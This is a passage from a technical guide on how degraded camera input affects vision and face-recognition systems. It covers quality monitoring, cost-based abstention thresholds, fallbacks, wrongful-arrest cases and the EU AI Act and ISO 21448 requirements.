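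Frame interpolation creates new frames between two existing ones by estimating how things moved. If someone stumbles and recovers between the two existing frames, the new frames will show them walking normally. Interpolation also repeats any error in the apparent motion. The wheel that turns four times a second and seems to turn backwards at five frames per second would turn backwards smoothly. Interpolation helps a tracker little, because the tracker already predicts where each person will be.

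VCM's interpolation has an advantage over interpolation added later because its encoder has access to every frame when it selects which to drop. But if the encoder's detector misses a small object, the encoder may drop the only frames that show it.

### Testing whether repair raises accuracy

Repair can still help by making an impaired picture look more like the model's training pictures. This can close part of the generalization gap, as super-resolution seems to have done in *Res-Bench*, but it can't close the information gap.

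*Enhancing Vision Language Corruption Robustness using Cross-Distribution & Prompted Denoisers* damaged pictures in 18 ways, including JPEG compression, and added errors such as typos to the questions. It then repaired the pictures, the questions or both, and tested five vision-language models. LLaVA-v1.6, InstructBLIP and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best when only the questions were repaired, while Janus-Pro and Idefics2 did best when both were repaired.

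For JPEG compression, the best repair network produced pictures with a structural similarity of 0.90 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Yet for three of the five models, using repaired pictures wasn't the best method overall. That ranking combines all 18 kinds of damage, so a model could still benefit from repairing JPEG pictures. The effect of repair varied with the damage. It helped Gemini with rain but caused its largest loss of accuracy on pictures with a wavy distortion. The results also come from older models.

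SPARC also shows that better-looking pictures are not always more useful. Its pictures scored worse than MS-ILLM's on three standard measures, but the robot did better with them. Kim and colleagues also retrained MS-ILLM for picture quality, and it did not match SPARC's success rate.

An operator considering a repair step should therefore add the repaired footage to the matched test as another version of the impaired footage, and compare the results with those of the retrained model. The test needs plenty of empty scenes, because a repair network that adds false detail can make a shadow look like a person. The test should also measure how long the repair takes, since a clearer picture that arrives too late may be worse than the original.

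## Watching input quality in use and refusing poor input

Tests before launch cover only the camera's condition at the time. Later, someone may knock it out of position, a spider may build a web across the lens, or a software update may reset the bitrate. The operator therefore has to keep measuring input quality and decide in advance when it is too poor for the system to answer from.

### What to measure and what it misses

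The normal values come from the pre-launch record of the input. Night footage needs to be compared with night footage from that record, because a weekly average can hide a fault that appears only after dark.

| Measurement | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Quantisation parameter and bitrate | Stronger compression | Blur, and damage from an earlier encoding |
| Gaps between timestamps | Lost frames, a lower frame rate | Repeated frames |
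| Height of detected objects | People too small for the model | People the detector didn't find |
| No-reference quality score | Blur, noise, bad exposure | Too few pixels on a distant object |
| Shift in the model's features | Changes nobody thought to measure | Changes confined to a small object |
| Model's confidence | Some difficult pictures | Confident errors and missed people |

At the example camera's fixed bitrate, the quantisation parameter is again the better measure of compression, but it can mislead. An out-of-focus lens leaves less fine detail to encode, so the parameter falls as if quality had improved. An unusually low value is therefore as worth checking as a high one.

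The operator should track the longest gap between timestamps in each minute. Timestamps won't reveal a frozen camera that keeps sending the same picture at regular intervals, but comparing successive frames will. A codec also repeats most blocks in a quiet scene, so several minutes without any change are a better sign of a fault than one second.

The heights of detected people can also mislead, because their average rises if the detector starts to miss the smallest people. Fixed landmarks avoid this problem. A gate 4 m wide, facing the example camera from 40 m away, should span 96 pixels. If it suddenly spans 64, the camera has probably switched to 1280 by 720.

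A no-reference quality score estimates quality from the picture alone, whereas VMAF compares the picture with the original. Ngan (2021), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites a standard that separates three meanings of quality: the properties of the source, the picture's likeness to the source, and its utility, or how much it is likely to help or harm the system's performance. An operator needs to measure utility, because software trained on people's opinions of photographs may give a high score to a clean, sharp view in which the person is only 10 pixels tall.

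To detect a shift in the model's features, the software can store the mean and spread of each feature during the acceptance test and compare later footage with them:

shift = |mean now − mean in the test| ÷ spread in the test

If a feature had a mean of 0.50 and a spread of 0.20 in the test, and its mean this week is 0.62, it has shifted by 0.6 times the spread. Snow can cause a large shift without doing any harm. But features averaged over the whole frame will hardly change if compression erases the person 40 m away, because that person covers only about 490 of the frame's two million pixels.

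A classifier can give a confident answer even when the input is inadequate. It usually divides 100 per cent probability among a fixed set of classes, which rarely includes one for images too blurred to classify. If it was trained only on good images, it was never trained to lower its confidence on bad ones. A fall in average confidence is still worth investigating.

None of this measures accuracy, so the operator also needs labelled examples from current footage. A guard could walk a set route 40 m from the camera, by day and by night, and check that the system reports each walk. If it reports all 30 of 30 walks, the operator can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate under those conditions is below about 10 per cent. Grother (2021) of NIST points out that faults in the design of a camera or its surroundings are typically systematic and persistent, so even a sample this small can expose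 a badly placed lamp.

### Choosing a refusal threshold

Suppose the example system has to decide whether each detected person is wearing a high-visibility jacket. A wrong answer costs €50 on average. If the system refuses to answer, a guard looks at the video instead, which costs €2. The following results for 1,000 labelled people are invented and serve only as an illustration:

| Minimum height at the model | Share refused | Wrong answers | Error rate of the answers given | Total cost |
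|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 101 of 1,000 | 10.1% | €5,050 |
| 20 pixels | 20% | 41 of 800 | 5.1% | €2,450 |
| 40 pixels | 50% | 11 of 500 | 2.2% | €1,550 |
| 80 pixels | 80% | 2 of 200 | 1.0% | €1,700 |

A minimum of 40 pixels is the cheapest. Raising it from 20 to 40 means 300 more refusals, which cost €600, but prevents 30 errors worth €1,500. Raising it again to 80 also costs €600 and prevents only nine errors, worth €450. The general rule is to refuse a group of pictures if:

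error rate of the group > cost of a refusal ÷ cost of an error

Here the limit on the error rate is 2 ÷ 50, or 4 per cent. The error rate is 10 per cent for people between 20 and 40 pixels tall and 3 per cent for those between 40 and 80, so the best minimum is 40 pixels. If a wrong answer cost €10 instead of €50, the limit would be 20 per cent and the best minimum would be 20 pixels.

The choice between 40 and 80 pixels is less certain than it looks in the table. Nine errors among 300 people are compatible with a true error rate from about 1.6 to 5.6 per cent, which includes the 4 per cent limit. Labelling more people of those heights would settle it. The limit also depends on the guard's accuracy. If the guard misjudges 5 per cent of the refused cases, each refusal really costs €4.50 and the limit rises to 9 per cent. The operator should then confirm the chosen threshold on fresh footage,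 because the best of several options usually looks a little better on the data used to pick it than it is.

A person's height in pixels has to be measured in the image the model receives, after any resizing. In the example camera's full frame, a person 41 m away is 40 pixels tall. If the software shrinks the frame to 640 pixels wide, a 40-pixel minimum excludes everyone more than 14 m away. A person 40 pixels tall also shows less detail in a noisy night image than in a clean daytime one, so night and day may need different minimums.

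The operator should break down refusals by place and hour. If almost all of them come from the far gate, the system is effectively not monitoring that gate, however low its overall error rate. A minimum height for detections also doesn't help with people the model fails to detect. Before the system reports that a place is empty, it needs to check the view itself, for example that the gate is visible and has its usual width.

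### What to do when the system refuses

The easiest response to poor input is often to get another view. Someone walking towards the example camera from 60 m away goes from 27 to 40 pixels tall in the image in about 14 seconds, so the software can wait. If the person is walking away, the software may need a second camera. With face photographs, a low quality score can trigger a new picture or a switch to another method of identification, according to NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality*. The photographer also needs to know what to change. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11*, Yang, Grother and colleagues (2023) evaluated software that detects specific defects in a picture instead of giving only one overall score.

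A system can also report something less specific when the input is poor. An image too poor to identify someone may still be good enough to report that a person is at the gate. The 2014 edition of the security-camera standard called for ten times as many pixels per metre to identify a stranger as to detect a person. Each kind of claim needs its own quality threshold, and if an image falls below the threshold for identification, the screen shouldn't show a name, even with a low percentage beside it.

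A person who takes over the decision can also get it wrong, because they see the same pixels as the model. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (2026) reports that whether reviewers detect a false face match depends on the recognition algorithm and its security setting. A stricter setting leaves fewer false matches, but those that remain may be the closest lookalikes, which are the hardest to reject. Reviewers should have the original clip and the option of answering "can't tell". It would also help if they formed their own judgement before seeing the system's.

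Stopping is the last resort, and it has to be safe. A robot arm can usually hold still, but a car on a motorway needs a planned manoeuvre to get out of traffic. A surveillance system that has stopped should display "not monitoring", because if it displays "no alarms", the guard will assume that nothing is happening.

### Face recognition from surveillance stills

Police face searches that use poor stills show what can happen without such a threshold. Face recognition software turns a face into a list of numbers and calculates how similar that list is to the lists for other faces. A typical search compares one picture of an unknown person, the probe, with a database of known people, the gallery.

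Face recognition software can return only candidates whose similarity exceeds a threshold, or it can return the closest candidates however weak the match. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026) describes the second setting as the one for investigations, where a person reviews the candidates. With that setting, even a picture too poor to identify anyone produces a list of names unless someone rejects it before the search.

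Modern face recognition algorithms can do very well with difficult pictures. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people, and searches found it from photographs with heavy shadow or with his head turned by 90 degrees. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) compared the best algorithms of 2015 and 2024 on the same videos in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)*. The table shows the share of people in the gallery whom the software failed to identify.

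| Videos | People in the gallery | Best in 2015 | Best in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 45% | 0% |
| Airport concourse | 48,000 | 35% | 5% |
| Public space, some old cameras | 4,800 | 26% | 1% |
| Television journalism | 935 | 62% | 20% |

The rows aren't comparable with each other because the number of false matches allowed ranged from 1 for the luggage videos to 100 for television. But the gains within each row are large. With a long lens and cooperative subjects, recognition was possible even at 300 m through turbulent air, but accuracy fell significantly from 650 m. A refusal rule based on distance alone would reject some usable pictures.

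Grother calls the range of conditions in which recognition works the "capture envelope", which includes limits on pose, lighting, blur, resolution and compression. Outside these limits, the software may miss the right person or, worse, match the wrong one. In one of Grother's examples, a picture of 32 by 24 pixels received a high similarity score against someone else. Grother advises keeping such input out of the network altogether. In 2021, Grother also named overexposure as a cause of some false matches. High similarity in these cases comes from how the network responds to poor pictures, so a strict similarity threshold won't prevent every false match.

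*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (Bhatta, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect with 127,317 portraits of 26,400 people. The study used each person's latest portrait as the probe and the older ones as the gallery. For every probe, it compared the highest similarity to a picture of the right person with the highest similarity to a picture of anyone else. If blur changed these scores from 0.80 and 0.45 to 0.40 and 0.42, for example, the search would return the wrong person instead of the right one.

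With good portraits, false identifications were rare for all three algorithms tested. When the researchers blurred the probe images or lowered their resolution past a certain point, the rate rose dramatically. Under these conditions, the difference between men and women was much larger than that between African-American and Caucasian people. The study used artificially damaged portraits, and real stills often combine several faults, so its breaking points can't serve directly as a refusal threshold.

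An automatic quality score would not have solved the problem either. NIST tests such scores on border photographs. It sets the similarity threshold so that 15 accurate algorithms miss 1 per cent of true matches, then discards the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest quality scores. A perfect quality measure would remove every failure. If 100 of 10,000 pictures fail but only 40 of them are among the 100 discarded, 60 failures remain and 60 usable pictures are lost. NIST reports that quality software doesn't always give low scores to the pictures that fail, and that it is better at finding the very worst pictures. Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions* described progress in 2025 as gradual.

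NIST's main quality test also counts only missed true matches. In a police search, the more dangerous error is a match with an innocent person. To measure that, a tester has to search for people known to be absent from the gallery and count how often the software returns a candidate above the match threshold. Repeating this at several face sizes would give the error rates needed to set a refusal threshold. Each use would need its own tests because, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), uses differ in human review, in the consequences of an error and in how likely the person is to be in the gallery.

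### Wrongful arrests

*Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) suggests that misplaced confidence in the accuracy of searches with surveillance pictures contributed to the documented wrongful arrests. This is the judgement of face-recognition researchers, not a court's finding.

The best-known case is that of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020 over the theft of watches from a shop. A search using a still from the shop's security video had returned an old driving-licence photograph of Williams. Police then put his photograph in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor who had seen the thief only on the video. She picked Williams, and the police obtained a warrant.

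The poor still image made a false match more likely, but the case can't show what a sharper one would have produced. As Bhatta and colleagues note, every candidate is wrong if the thief's picture isn't in the gallery, even when the image is excellent. In 100 searches where 40 of the people sought aren't in the gallery, even a flawless algorithm with no threshold would return a wrong first candidate 40 times.

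The investigators decided to treat the result as grounds for a lineup. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, and a witness who compared his photograph with that video unsurprisingly saw a resemblance too, so the lineup largely repeated the first test. Independent evidence, such as where Williams was at the time of the theft, could have exposed the error. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) examines this practice of placing a search's closest lookalike in a lineup. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based only on a face-recognition result, or on that result plus a lineup that follows directly from it.

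A minimum standard for image quality might have prevented the search, and a rule requiring independent evidence would have been a safeguard even with a good picture. An operator needs both, because each prevents some errors that the other misses.

Shops have made similar mistakes. Hom and colleagues cite the US pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission. The commission's 2023 complaint also criticised the company for failing to prevent the use of low-quality pictures. Rite Aid chose which pictures went into the system, so it was responsible for that failure in a way it would not have been for an isolated bad frame.

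### Legal duties and standards

The United States has no general federal statute on face recognition by state and local police, according to background material in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), which cites congressional reports. Rules vary between states and cities, so an operator has to check whether the local rules set a minimum image quality.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies only to systems the Act classes as high-risk. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their lives. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those in their surroundings. Backup or fail-safe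 plans are one permitted way to achieve this.

Article 15 sets no minimum resolution, bitrate or frame rate. It doesn't explicitly require the stated accuracy to hold for poor images, so a buyer should ask for results at the object sizes and compression levels of the actual camera. A refusal threshold with a tested fallback seems a reasonable way to meet the duty of resilience, but Article 15 doesn't prescribe one. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal difficulties and shortcomings in these provisions.

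The duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late:

| High-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components under Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

A system already on the market or in use before its date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A police force that starts using a face-search system in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design could therefore run it for almost four years before Article 15 applies.

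Article 14 of the Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a remote biometric identification match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities.

For road vehicles, the AI Act leaves most technical requirements to separate vehicle-approval law. The relevant international standard, ISO 21448 (2022), on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise even though no part has broken, such as a camera that works as designed but can't distinguish a pedestrian against a low sun. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faults in the electronics. Under ISO 21448, developers look for the conditions that can trigger a dangerous error, assess the risk, and improve the function or restrict its use. They then test the result and keep watching for unknown hazards once the vehicles are on the road.

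ISO 21448 prescribes this process rather than a universal minimum for resolution or frame rate, so the developer has to derive the limits for each function. In the earlier braking example, a rate of 2 frames per second delayed braking by up to 21 m. If the function has only 10 m to spare, the developer could require a lower speed whenever the frame rate drops that low, or have the car hand control to the driver in time for them to react.
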